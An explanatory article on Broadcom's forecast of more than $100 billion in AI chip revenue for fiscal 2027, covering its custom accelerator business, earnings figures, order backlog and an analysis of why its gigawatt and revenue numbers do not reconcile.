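# Broadcom's forecast of more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue for 2027

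## What does Broadcom make for AI companies?

Broadcom is an American technology company that designs chips and sells software for corporate data centers. Its fastest-growing business is helping a handful of AI companies design their own chips and supplying them with the finished chips. In March 2026, it forecast that its AI chip revenue would exceed $100 billion in fiscal 2027. Its total revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $64 billion.

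The company grew through takeovers. Its oldest part started in 1961 as Hewlett-Packard's semiconductor arm and became an independent firm, Avago Technologies, in 2005. Avago bought the chip designer Broadcom Corporation for $37 billion in 2016 and took its name. Most of the software business also came from takeovers. Morningstar's *Broadcom Inc*, a profile for investors, lists VMware, Brocade, CA Technologies and Symantec among the firms that went into it. VMware, the best known of them, makes software that divides one physical server into many virtual ones.

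Hock Tan has been Broadcom's chief executive since March 2006, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Much of what outsiders know about the AI business comes from Tan's remarks to stock analysts on quarterly earnings calls. In the quarter that ended in early August, AI chips brought in 56% of revenue and software 30%, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call of September 2, 2026. The rest came from chips for phones, broadband equipment, storage and other older markets.

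Broadcom makes custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, and networking equipment for AI companies. An XPU is a chip designed for one customer's AI workloads, while networking equipment, such as switches, moves data among AI chips. Broadcom's forecast is for AI semiconductor revenue, which combines sales of both kinds of product. Broadcom (2025) credited both when it predicted that this revenue would double in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

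### Google's TPU and the customers that followed

The custom accelerator business grew around Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Broadcom has worked on the TPU since the first generation, turning Google's architecture into a chip design that a factory can make. Google began using the first version in its data centers in 2015, after 15 months of development, and disclosed it the next year. That chip could only run models that had already been trained. The second version, in 2017, could also train new ones, and Google connected 256 of them in a single cluster. Clusters of Ironwood, the seventh generation, have up to 9,216 chips. In April 2026 Google split a generation into two designs for the first time, the 8t mainly for training and the 8i mainly for inference. Broadcom supplies the 8i, and the Taiwanese firm MediaTek supplies the 8t.

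Other companies started much later than Google. Tan told analysts in September that Google had been doing this for ten years, Meta for three and OpenAI for two or three, according to StatementDog's transcript. Broadcom now has six XPU customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the largest, although its chips from Broadcom are Google's TPUs rather than its own design.

### From a customer's design to a finished chip

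A custom accelerator passes through many hands, and Broadcom's are on it near the beginning and again at the end.

| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the architecture to suit the models | Customer |
| Supplying ready-made circuits for data links and memory connections | Broadcom |
| Physical design, up to tape-out | Broadcom |
| Making the wafers | Foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
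| Designing the package | Broadcom |
| Packaging, assembly and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor and other contractors |
| Selling the finished chip, or in some cases a whole rack | Broadcom |
| Writing the software and running the models | Customer |

The customer's engineers start with its AI models. They know which calculations take up most of the running time, so they can decide how large the chip's arithmetic units should be, how many bits each number needs, how much data the chip must store nearby and how many chips must work together. The division of work between the customer and Broadcom varies. Broadcom describes its contribution as a platform that combines the customer's logic with memory, processor cores and high-speed links. Its marketing piece *An Open Alternative in the Artificial Intelligence Silicon Era* compares the platform to a racing car that takes the customer's custom engine.

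In physical design, engineers turn the customer's logic into a chip layout. They place tens of billions of transistors and route the wires between them. They must deliver power to every block without overheating it and distribute the clock signal so that distant parts of the chip stay synchronized. The layout also includes circuits that Broadcom has developed over many years and reuses across customers.

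The most important of these are SerDes (serializer/deserializer) circuits. Inside a chip, data travels along many slow parallel wires, and there isn't room to run them all to a neighboring chip. A SerDes combines the data into a few very fast streams, and a matching circuit at the other end spreads it out again. At 200 gigabits a second over one lane, with the usual signaling method of two bits per pulse, each pulse lasts about ten trillionths of a second and travels a millimeter or two along the copper in that time. The pulses blur into each other on the way, and the receiving circuit has to correct for this. This is analog engineering, where automated design tools help much less than they do with ordinary logic.

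Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. An error found afterwards can force a respin, which means correcting the design and manufacturing it again, and delays the chip by months. Tan claims that Broadcom has consistently brought TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, and without respins. Whether customers could manage this part alone is a separate question.

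Broadcom then hands the work to outside manufacturers. Its own factories make specialized parts such as lasers and radio filters, and it depends on TSMC for nearly everything else. TSMC supplied about 95% of Broadcom's wafers in fiscal 2025, according to Medici List, a website that summarizes company filings. Nvidia also buys its most advanced wafers from TSMC, so Broadcom and Nvidia compete for factory space as well as for customers.

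One piece of silicon, or die, is no longer enough for a leading AI chip. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 850 square millimeters at a time, so designers who want a bigger processor have to join several dies in one package. Broadcom's lead design, according to a company announcement carried by TechPowerUp, combines four compute dies, a fifth die that handles input and output, and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Some of the dies are stacked face to face, and TSMC's packaging process connects them to the memory beside them. The package also needs a substrate, the layered board that joins it to the circuit board below. Contractors test the dies before and after assembly because one bad die can ruin the whole package.

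Broadcom sells the finished part with the memory inside, so the price of the memory counts as Broadcom's revenue even though another company made it. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, cited the growing memory content of XPUs as one reason the company keeps a smaller share of each sales dollar as gross profit. A good part of the forecast $100 billion in revenue would therefore go to memory makers and TSMC.

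### How a custom accelerator differs from a GPU

The usual alternative is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a general-purpose AI chip sold to many customers, mainly by Nvidia. Both kinds of chip spend most of their time multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers that make up a neural network. But a GPU has to suit thousands of buyers with different models, including some who use it for scientific simulation, while the designers of a custom accelerator can leave out whatever their one customer does not need. Google's first TPU had no graphics hardware and devoted much of its silicon to a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers. Data moved through the grid from each multiplier to its neighbor, so the chip could use each number it fetched from memory in many calculations.

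Tan gives the example of mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary "dense" network, every input goes through every weight (the numbers the model learned in training). A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a fragment of text). Tan says GPUs are built for dense matrix multiplication and are less well suited to such models.

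Suppose a chip processes 256 tokens together. In a dense layer, it uses each weight it reads from memory for all 256 tokens. If the layer instead has 64 experts and the router picks four for each token, each expert handles an average of 16 tokens (256 × 4 / 64). The chip then does 16 multiplications per weight it reads instead of 256, so its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for memory. All 64 experts still have to be stored, usually across several chips, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. A designer who knows that the customer's models work this way can devote less silicon to arithmetic and more to memory and links.

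The contrast is real but smaller than Tan suggests. Each expert is a small dense matrix, which a GPU can process well, and operators can keep a GPU busy by processing more tokens at once. Nvidia also adapts each generation of its chips to current models. Tan has an interest in the comparison because Broadcom sells the alternative. He claims more broadly, in StatementDog's transcript, that an XPU performs at least as well on the customer's own workloads for less than half the cost.

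The customer has to pay for a specialized chip's design before it receives any chips, and needs enough volume to earn the money back. If a design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $5,000 compared with a GPU (both figures are only for illustration), the project breaks even at 200,000 chips. The need for volume rules out almost everyone except the largest AI developers, which is much of the reason Broadcom has only six such customers. Specialization is also technically risky, because the architects must guess what models will look like when the chip arrives years later. A GPU is the safer choice if they guess wrong.

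Broadcom shares in the risk because most custom accelerators have only one possible buyer, whereas a GPU that one buyer turns down can be sold to another. The main exception is Google's TPUs, which Anthropic also uses. Even in fiscal 2025, before most of the growth in AI sales, Broadcom estimated that five end customers accounted for about 40% of its revenue, and it warned investors that losing any of them could materially harm its business.

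Jon Peddie Research, which follows the chip industry, argues that the largest cloud companies have stopped treating custom chips as a supplement to GPUs and are building separate computing systems around the custom chips. This is clearly true of Google, which has had TPUs for ten years. It is too early to say the same of OpenAI, whose first chip Broadcom began shipping only in the summer of 2026.

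### Training and inference

Training creates a model. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights a little. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

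Inference runs the finished model for users. The weights stay fixed, and data goes through the network in one direction. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read all the weights used to produce it, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. The TPU 8i reads 8.6 terabytes a second, so it can go through 100 gigabytes of weights at most 86 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators partly get around this by serving many users on each pass.

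Google's two newest chips reflect the difference. The 8t, for training, has a peak speed of 12.6 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 10.1 quadrillion for the 8i. The 8i has a third more high-bandwidth memory (288 gigabytes compared with 216) and can read it about a third faster.

Companies that design their own accelerators have usually started with inference. Google did so in 2015. OpenAI's first chip is for inference, and the accelerator that Broadcom is making for Meta is for inference and recommendation, the ranking of posts and advertisements. This is probably because inference is an easier target. A company knows the details of the model it already offers to the public, while its researchers may change their training methods several times before a new chip is ready. The software is also simpler because inference only runs forwards through the network, and a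 failed chip interrupts some users' requests instead of a training run across the whole cluster. The cost of inference also rises with every additional user, so a small saving on each answer adds up quickly for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Gigawatts and fiscal years

AI companies measure their largest chip orders in gigawatts. A gigawatt of compute is enough AI chips and supporting equipment to draw a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Tan told analysts that Anthropic was deploying one gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026 but did not say how many chips that was.

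The unit measures the power the chips consume, which is useful because electricity, and the buildings wired to deliver it, take longer to arrange than almost anything else in an AI data center. A customer knows how much power it will have at a site in two years, but may not yet know which chip it will install there. Chips also vary so much between generations that a simple count isn't very informative.

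Gigawatts are also a convenient unit for Broadcom because the dollar value of each one stays fairly steady. Tan explained on the same call that newer chips cost more but also draw more power, so fewer of them fit into a gigawatt. For example, if a chip costs $10,000 and needs one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt can power a million of them, for a total of $10 billion. If the next generation costs $20,000 and needs two kilowatts, a gigawatt can power half a million, and the total is still $10 billion. (These prices are invented; what Broadcom actually earns per gigawatt is harder to determine.) The total stays steady only if price and power rise together, which isn't guaranteed. Gigawatts also don't measure useful work, since a better chip does more with the same electricity.

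Broadcom ends its fiscal year on the Sunday nearest October 31 and names it after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on November 1, 2026, and Broadcom plans to report the results on December 9. Fiscal 2027 is under way and runs to October 31, 2027. A chip that Broadcom ships in November 2027 will therefore count toward fiscal 2028, although the customer may think of it as part of its 2027 expansion. Broadcom can also ship chips in fiscal 2027 to a data center that does not switch them on until the following year.

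## What did Broadcom report and forecast in March 2026?

On March 4, 2026, Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $19.3 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on February 1. That was 29% more than a year earlier. AI semiconductor revenue was $8.4 billion, up 106%, and the company expected it to reach $10.7 billion in the next quarter. Tan gave the $100 billion forecast later that afternoon, on the call with analysts.

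### The first-quarter results

Broadcom's revenue was $4.4 billion higher than in the same quarter of fiscal 2025, and AI chips accounted for about $4.3 billion of the increase. Software revenue grew by 1%, to $6.8 billion, and sales of other chips stayed at about $4.1 billion.

Within AI, sales of custom accelerators rose 140% and sales of networking parts rose 60%. Given the $8.4 billion total, these growth rates imply roughly $5.6 billion in accelerator sales and $2.8 billion in networking sales.

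The quarter was slightly better than analysts had expected. In a preview for S&P Global, Negi (2026) gave their average forecast for AI revenue as $8.2 billion, the same as Broadcom's own. Accelerator revenue grew 140%, as they had expected, but networking revenue grew faster than the 37% they had forecast. Total revenue beat the average estimate by less than 1%, according to the figures in SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom's AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026).

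Net income was $7.3 billion, up 34%. Broadcom prefers to emphasize adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and several other costs, which was $13.1 billion, or 68% of revenue. Adjusted EBITDA is much higher than net income partly because it excludes $2.2 billion that Broadcom paid employees in shares and about $2 billion of amortization, the gradual writing down of technology and customer contracts acquired in takeovers.

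For the second quarter, Broadcom forecast total revenue of $22.0 billion, 47% more than a year earlier, with adjusted EBITDA again at 68% of revenue.

### The wording of the forecast

Tan told analysts that Broadcom could foresee "AI revenue from chips, just chips, in excess of $100 billion in 2027". When questioned, he said the figure would be "significantly in excess" of $100 billion but did not say by how much. The company did not give a more exact number until September, when it forecast about $115 billion.

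The words "just chips" matter because Broadcom also sells some complete racks. A rack contains power supplies, cooling equipment and other parts that add to the price but have little to do with Broadcom's own technology. Tan seems to have meant that the forecast did not depend on revenue from those parts. The memory inside each accelerator's package still counts toward the forecast.

Analysts repeatedly asked what the $100 billion consisted of, and Tan sometimes answered and sometimes dodged, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), a financial news site that covered the call live. Analysts at Melius Research linked the forecast to about 10 gigawatts of customer demand, Reuters reporters Jose and Bajwa (2026) wrote in *Broadcom jumps as $100 billion AI forecast signals gains in Nvidia-dominated market*.

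It was also unclear at first whether "2027" meant the calendar year or Broadcom's fiscal year, which starts and ends about two months earlier. By the June earnings call, the company was forecasting more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The fiscal-year target is harder to meet when sales are growing quickly. If sales doubled every year at a steady rate, $100 billion in fiscal 2027 would correspond to about $112 billion in calendar 2027.

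### What Broadcom had said before March

Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion in fiscal 2025, up 65% from the year before. Meeting the March forecast would require it to grow at least fivefold in two years. Revenue of $100 billion a year averages $25 billion a quarter, compared with the $8.4 billion Broadcom had just reported.

The best earlier sign of such growth was Broadcom's order backlog. On December 11, 2025, Tan told analysts that the company had more than $73 billion in AI orders, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The orders included accelerators, switches, lasers and other parts for AI data centers.

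Tan expected to deliver the $73 billion of orders over the next 18 months, and agreed when an analyst restated this as six quarters. Six quarters from the start of fiscal 2026 end in early May 2027, so the period covers all of fiscal 2026 but only the first half of fiscal 2027. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, calculated on the call that this meant roughly $50 billion for fiscal 2026.

Tan described the $73 billion as a minimum. Broadcom's products take six months to a year from order to delivery, so customers could still order more for the later part of the period. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* quoted Tan warning analysts not to treat the backlog as the revenue for those 18 months, because the company fully expected more bookings.

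By a rough calculation, these orders could have covered only a little more than half of the $100 billion, even if all those left after the second quarter had been for fiscal 2027. First-quarter revenue and second-quarter guidance add up to $19.1 billion, and given the delivery times, nearly all of that must have come from orders Broadcom already had in December. That left about $54 billion for the following four quarters, of which only the last two belong to fiscal 2027. Spread evenly, the remaining orders would have supplied about $27 billion of that year's revenue.

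So customers had not yet ordered much of the $100 billion when Tan announced the backlog. That alone isn't alarming, since a customer that wanted chips in the summer of 2027 didn't need to order them in 2025. But the March forecast depended on substantial orders beyond that backlog, as well as on delivering existing orders on time.

### How firm was the forecast?

Broadcom describes its future sales in several ways, and the figures are not equally reliable.

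| Measure | What it includes | Figure around the time of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly guidance | Sales the company expects in the current quarter | $10.7 billion of AI revenue |
| Order backlog | Orders that customers have placed and Broadcom has not yet delivered | More than $73 billion of AI orders, as of December |
| Contractual commitment | Firm amounts under contracts lasting more than a year that customers can't cancel at will | $45.0 billion for the whole company, as of February 1 |
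| Line of sight | Sales expected from customers' plans, whether or not they have ordered | More than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027 |

Quarterly guidance is the most reliable of these. The second quarter was a month old on March 4, so its chips must have been in production or close to it. Broadcom's recent record is also good. It forecast $8.2 billion of AI revenue for the first quarter and reported $8.4 billion, and second-quarter AI revenue came to $10.8 billion.

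Broadcom's reported backlog was much larger than its contractual commitments. In December, the company put its total backlog, including software, at $162 billion. Its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter that ended on February 1 listed about $45.0 billion in remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for firm commitments. Broadcom expected to recognize about a third of that, or $15 billion, as revenue within 12 months.

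Much of the gap probably comes from how remaining performance obligations are defined. They exclude contracts with an original length of a year or less, which could include many ordinary chip orders, and contracts that customers may end at any time, although Broadcom says customers generally don't use that right. The $45.0 billion is therefore a poor guide to future sales, as Broadcom warns, and better indicates how little long-term revenue the company could legally count on when Tan made the forecast.

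"Line of sight" is the weakest of the four. It is not an accounting term, so a company can decide how likely a sale must be before counting it.

There are still good reasons to take the phrase seriously. Broadcom works with each accelerator customer for years before production starts and has to reserve factory space long before the customer needs the chips, so customers have to share their plans unusually early. Tan also said in March that Broadcom had secured enough leading-edge wafers and high-bandwidth memory through 2028, which suggests that it had more than vague hopes of demand. But customers can easily revise their plans until they sign a contract. Broadcom could understand those plans well and still be wrong about the revenue, for instance if a customer can't raise the money for its data centers.

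Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on May 3 gave the forecast stronger support. The company reported firm commitments of $164.6 billion, more than three times as much as in February, including a new long-term contract for custom AI accelerators. It expected to recognize about 30% of the total, or $49 billion, as revenue over the next 12 months. Broadcom did not disclose the size of the new contract, and the total includes software, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the $100 billion is under contract.

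By September, Tan was saying that Broadcom had secured the supply for about $115 billion of AI revenue in 2027 and had "line of sight" to the $230 billion it forecast for fiscal 2028, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Secured supply is a stronger basis for a forecast than "line of sight", though it doesn't mean that customers have committed to buy.

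Broadcom's press release of March 4 contains guidance for the second quarter but not the $100 billion forecast. In the release, Broadcom warns that actual results may differ materially from its guidance and that it has no duty to update its projections unless the law requires it. US securities law gives companies broad protection against lawsuits over incorrect forecasts, as long as they label them as forecasts and warn investors about the main risks. The risks Broadcom lists include the loss of significant customers and changes in the timing and volume of their demand, which are particularly relevant to the $100 billion forecast because it depends on so few buyers.

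### How the share price reacted

Broadcom's shares rose 4% in after-hours trading on March 4, according to SiliconANGLE, and were up more than 6% in premarket trading the next morning. Jose and Bajwa calculated that the premarket gain would add over $94 billion to the company's market value if it lasted. Far fewer people trade outside regular hours, so these prices can change a lot once the market opens. The change at the close on March 5 would better measure how investors received the news.

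Broadcom's shares had fallen 8.3% in 2026 before the announcement, and Nvidia's had fallen too. Investors worried that heavy spending on AI might not earn enough to justify the high prices of technology stocks. The premarket gain would have recovered most of Broadcom's loss for the year.

The 6% rise in the share price looks modest next to a forecast of fivefold growth. Investors may have already expected much of that growth, since the December backlog also suggested it. However, 24/7 Wall St. predicted that night that analysts would have to raise their 2027 estimates, which suggests that the forecast was higher than many had assumed. Some investors may also have doubted that Broadcom's customers could keep spending at this rate. The share price alone can't show which explanation mattered more.

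### The $10 billion share buyback

On the same day, Broadcom announced that its board had authorized the company to buy back up to $10 billion of its own shares by December 31, 2026. When a company buys and cancels its own shares, each remaining share has a larger claim on its profits. Broadcom does not have to buy any particular amount and can suspend or end the program at any time.

The new program is separate from the $7.8 billion of shares that Broadcom bought in the first quarter. Those purchases came under an April 2025 program, which the board had extended to the end of 2026 and increased from $10 billion to $11 billion. Only $700 million of that program was left on February 1. Including $3.1 billion of dividends, Broadcom paid its shareholders $10.9 billion in the quarter, more than its $8.0 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending).

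Broadcom has bought back little stock since. It spent $600 million on its shares in the quarter that ended on May 3, which left $10.1 billion available under the two programs. The company did not say which program it used. The older one had $700 million left before these purchases, so Broadcom may not have used any of the new $10 billion. Broadcom (2026) reported no repurchases in the quarter that ended on August 2.

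Broadcom had $24.0 billion in cash at the end of that quarter, even after spending $5.6 billion to pay down debt, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain the pause. The share price may have been a factor, but the company has not said so. In the first quarter it bought 23 million shares at an average of roughly $340 each. The stock closed at $327.08 on November 30, still below that average, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

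Even if Broadcom used the whole $10 billion authorization, it would buy back less than 1% of its shares at their March value. The Reuters estimate of a $94 billion gain implies that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion then. The results due on December 9 should show whether Broadcom bought any more shares between August and the start of November. Both programs expire at the end of December.

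## How many gigawatts of chips does $100 billion represent?

$100 billion buys three to five gigawatts of Broadcom's chips at the price Tan gave in September. But Tan has also said that Broadcom plans to ship about 10 gigawatts in 2027, when it expects about $115 billion of AI revenue. These figures are inconsistent, and analysts have asked about them on every earnings call since March.

### What analysts asked, and what Tan answered

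Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon raised the problem on the March call, having counted eight or nine gigawatts in customers' plans for 2027. According to MarketBeat, Rasgon had assumed that Broadcom earned about $20 billion per gigawatt, and Vivek Arya of Bank of America had a similar figure for the gigawatt that Anthropic was to deploy in 2026. Tan replied that the count was close to 10 and that the price was "not far" off. Ten gigawatts at $20 billion each would bring in $200 billion, twice the $100 billion in the forecast.

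In March, the $200 billion figure didn't strictly contradict Tan's forecast of *more than* $100 billion. An optimistic investor could have concluded that the forecast was very cautious.

Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen tried again in June, according to the transcript published by VectorShift. He recalled a range of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt and pointed out that 10 gigawatts would bring in far more than $100 billion. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would increase with each generation of chips, which would widen the gap. On the same call, Tan told Rasgon that Broadcom still planned to ship 10 gigawatts in 2027, with more in the second half of the year.

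The September forecasts made the optimistic reading harder to defend, since "approximately $115 billion" is an estimate, not a minimum. On Broadcom's call that month, Rasgon counted about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028, which put the new forecasts at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon said competitors had suggested about $40 billion.

Tan accepted the count but said that not all 30 gigawatts would necessarily go into production within the two fiscal years. He treated the low price as a selling point, saying Rasgon had just shown that custom accelerators cost less than half as much as GPUs. Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho later asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with newer chips. Tan answered that Broadcom sells $20 billion to $30 billion of products into each gigawatt, which is about twice Rasgon's result or more. This was the last question of the call, so nobody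 asked Tan to reconcile the two answers.

### The calculation

The two forecasts add up to $345 billion, which Tan rounded to $350 billion. How many gigawatts that represents depends entirely on the price:

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts in $115 billion (fiscal 2027) | Gigawatts in $345 billion (fiscal 2027 and 2028) | Share of the 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | 10 | 30 | 100% |
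| $15 billion | 7.7 | 23 | 77% |
| $20 billion | 5.8 | 17.3 | 58% |
| $30 billion | 3.8 | 11.5 | 38% |

At the price Tan gave Rakesh, Broadcom would ship about four to six of the 10 gigawatts in fiscal 2027, and about 12 to 17 of the 30 gigawatts over both years.

The total of 30 gigawatts is partly an estimate. Tan gave figures for Anthropic (five gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028), OpenAI (1.3 and then more than five) and Meta (three through 2028), which come to a little over 24. The other six or so would have to cover Google and two customers that Broadcom hasn't named. Tan gave only a dollar figure for Google, tens of billions a year. But he agreed that the six customers would take 30 gigawatts if they could get it all in place.

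The discrepancy remains even without the less certain part of the count. Anthropic and OpenAI alone account for 6.3 gigawatts in 2027. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that is $126 billion, more than Broadcom expects from all its AI customers that year. For 2028, the two companies would bring in at least $300 billion, compared with a forecast of $230 billion.

Some of the AI revenue also comes from networking parts for clusters of other companies' chips. That revenue isn't tied to any of the 30 gigawatts, so the true average revenue per gigawatt in Rasgon's count must be somewhat below $11.5 billion if all those gigawatts ship.

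### Fewer gigawatts than the customers want

Tan's explanation is that the gigawatts are what customers want, while the dollar forecast is what Broadcom thinks will happen. Broadcom looks at each customer's sites and power supply before it counts an order in the forecast, and it has to find enough wafers, memory and substrates. Tan said demand exceeded the $115 billion for which Broadcom had secured supply. Millward (2026) wrote in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that the forecast looked conservative to some analysts on the call.

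This must be part of the answer. The agreements themselves leave room for later delivery. The April filing that Pattanaik (2026), in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*, reported gave Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts "from" 2027, which doesn't mean that all of it would arrive that year. Mizuho's analysts seem to have assumed that it wouldn't. They estimated that Anthropic would bring Broadcom $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Quinn, a writer for the technology site DIGIT. If the first figure is for one gigawatt, the second is for two at the same price. (Both the filing and the estimate came before Tan put Anthropic's 2027 deployment at five gigawatts.)

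Tan said that Broadcom judged the number to be "somewhat less" than 30, but it would be 17 at $20 billion per gigawatt and fewer than 12 at $30 billion. Both are further below 30 than "somewhat less" would usually mean.

The June call is even harder to reconcile with this explanation. Tan said then that Broadcom was planning to *ship* 10 gigawatts in 2027, not that customers hoped to deploy that much. He also said he was comfortable with the supply of wafers and memory for that year. If Broadcom now expects to ship only four to six gigawatts, its plans have shrunk a great deal since June, yet it presented the September forecast as an increase.

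Broadcom may also be keeping its forecast low. Tan told analysts that the company tries to be conservative because analysts always publish a bigger number afterward. Broadcom's recent record suggests that caution can explain only so much. In December 2025 the backlog pointed to roughly $50 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026, by Arya's calculation, and Broadcom now expects $58 billion, or 16% more. Going from $115 billion to $200 billion would be a 74% increase.

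### Differences between customers

Revenue per gigawatt varies by customer, because one may order a bigger chip with more memory or buy more of its switches from Broadcom. An average of $11.5 billion could therefore include some customers at $20 billion and others far below it.

Anthropic makes up so much of the total that differences between customers can solve the problem only if it is one of the customers that bring in less per gigawatt. But the $20 billion figure seems to have come from Anthropic's orders. If Anthropic's five gigawatts in 2027 bring in $20 billion each, or $100 billion in total, that leaves $15 billion for the other five gigawatts, or $3 billion each. Google alone is supposed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year. In 2028, Anthropic's 10 gigawatts would bring in $200 billion at the same rate, leaving $30 billion for everyone else, including the more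 than five gigawatts planned for OpenAI.

Customers might also measure a gigawatt differently. A data center uses some of its electricity for cooling and loses some in its power equipment. If these take a fifth of the total, a one-gigawatt site has only 0.8 gigawatts for computing, and $20 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment becomes $16 billion per gigawatt of site. Tan did not say which measure he used. The difference in measurement could account for a few billion dollars per gigawatt, but not for the whole gap.

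### Chips or complete racks

A more promising explanation is that the higher price is for racks and the forecast is for chips. Anthropic's first orders, worth $21 billion, were for racks of Ironwood TPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*. Anthropic's agreement with Google was expected to bring more than one gigawatt online in 2026. If the orders were for that capacity, they cost about $20 billion per gigawatt, the figure Rasgon and Arya used in March.

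Tan had already limited the March forecast to chips, and in June he ruled out any rack revenue, telling Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank, "No rack. It's all chips." The investor who writes as nikhs concluded in *Broadcom 2QFY26* that models crediting Broadcom with revenue from full racks had overestimated its revenue per gigawatt. If rack systems cost $20 billion per gigawatt and Broadcom's chips made up 57% or 58% of that price, the chips would bring in about $11.5 billion per gigawatt, and the discrepancy would disappear.

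Tan's answer to Rakesh is the main evidence against this. He called the $20 billion to $30 billion "our content", three months after insisting that Broadcom sold only chips. He may have been thinking of the value of whole racks. In June he spoke loosely of "content dollars or racks per gigawatt", and in September he mentioned that customers sometimes ask for racks. Still, that would be an odd slip on a point he had been so firm about.

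The financing of Anthropic's chips is another clue to the price. Broadcom (2026) announced in June that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would lead a $35 billion transaction for more than one gigawatt of Anthropic's computing capacity. *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, by Campbell and Pau, described it as a $35 billion order of chips. Taken literally, that description could put the price above even Tan's range.

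It is very unlikely that all $35 billion is Broadcom's AI revenue for this one gigawatt. Broadcom delivered Ironwood to Anthropic in high volume in its third quarter and expected to deliver faster in the fourth. Its AI revenue from all customers should total $38.4 billion for those two quarters ($16.7 billion reported and $21.7 billion forecast). If most of Anthropic's chips shipped in that half-year, $35 billion would leave almost nothing for Google, which was also buying TPUs in high volume, or for networking sold to anyone else. The $35 billion probably also covers other equipment or financing costs. A price of $20 billion would fit Broadcom's revenue, but so would $12 billion, so this comparison doesn't settle which of the lower figures is right.

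### The gap between shipping and deployment

Tan also pointed out that a customer needs a finished building with power before it can deploy the chips it has received. This matters a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why Broadcom's revenue should be low.

Broadcom records a sale when it delivers the chips, which is before the customer switches them on. A late building therefore reduces Broadcom's revenue only if Broadcom holds back the shipment. Otherwise, Broadcom still gets the revenue while the chips wait in storage. Because volumes are growing so quickly, the chips Broadcom ships in any year should be worth more than those its customers switch on that year, so the normal delay between delivery and switching on makes the discrepancy slightly worse.

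Using the fiscal year, by contrast, lowers the count, because it leaves out the last and busiest two months of calendar 2027. If AI revenue doubles over the year at a steady rate, the $115 billion becomes about $129 billion for the calendar year. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that raises the count from 5.8 gigawatts to 6.5, still well short of 10. This increase disappears if customers need about two months to install the chips, because the chips Broadcom ships in fiscal 2027 would then start running in calendar 2027.

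### Why revenue per gigawatt might stay stable

Tan expects revenue per gigawatt to stay about the same, whatever it is today, because newer accelerators both cost more and draw more power. It would rise if prices grew faster than power use. For example, a chip that cost 50% more but needed only 25% more power would raise revenue per gigawatt by 20%.

The forecasts are consistent with a stable price per gigawatt. Both $115 billion for 10 gigawatts and $230 billion for 20 work out to $11.5 billion per gigawatt, even though several customers will move to new chips in between. But Tan's argument is about the trend in price, so it would work equally well at $11.5 billion or $25 billion per gigawatt.

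Price and power may not rise together. A shortage, for example, can make memory more expensive without increasing the power it draws. In June, Tan gave two different answers about dollars per gigawatt. He told Ben Reitzes of Melius Research that the figure was relatively stable, but told Buchalter that it would grow with each generation, as Broadcom put several dies, processor cores and a lot of high-bandwidth memory into each accelerator. Both answers could be right if he expects slow growth, but in September he again described the figure as stable.

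Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to expect a much steeper rise. Reitzes recalled Huang predicting that the full cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure would rise from a little over $50 billion toward $100 billion this decade, with computing equipment accounting for much of the increase. If the cost of custom accelerators per gigawatt rose at the same rate, Broadcom could reach $230 billion in 2028 with far fewer than 20 gigawatts.

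### What remains unexplained

Three of Broadcom's figures can't all be right: 10 gigawatts shipped in 2027, $20 billion to $30 billion of revenue per gigawatt, and about $115 billion of total revenue. Broadcom has not said how many gigawatts the $115 billion covers, and Tan acknowledged in September that he had left this out.

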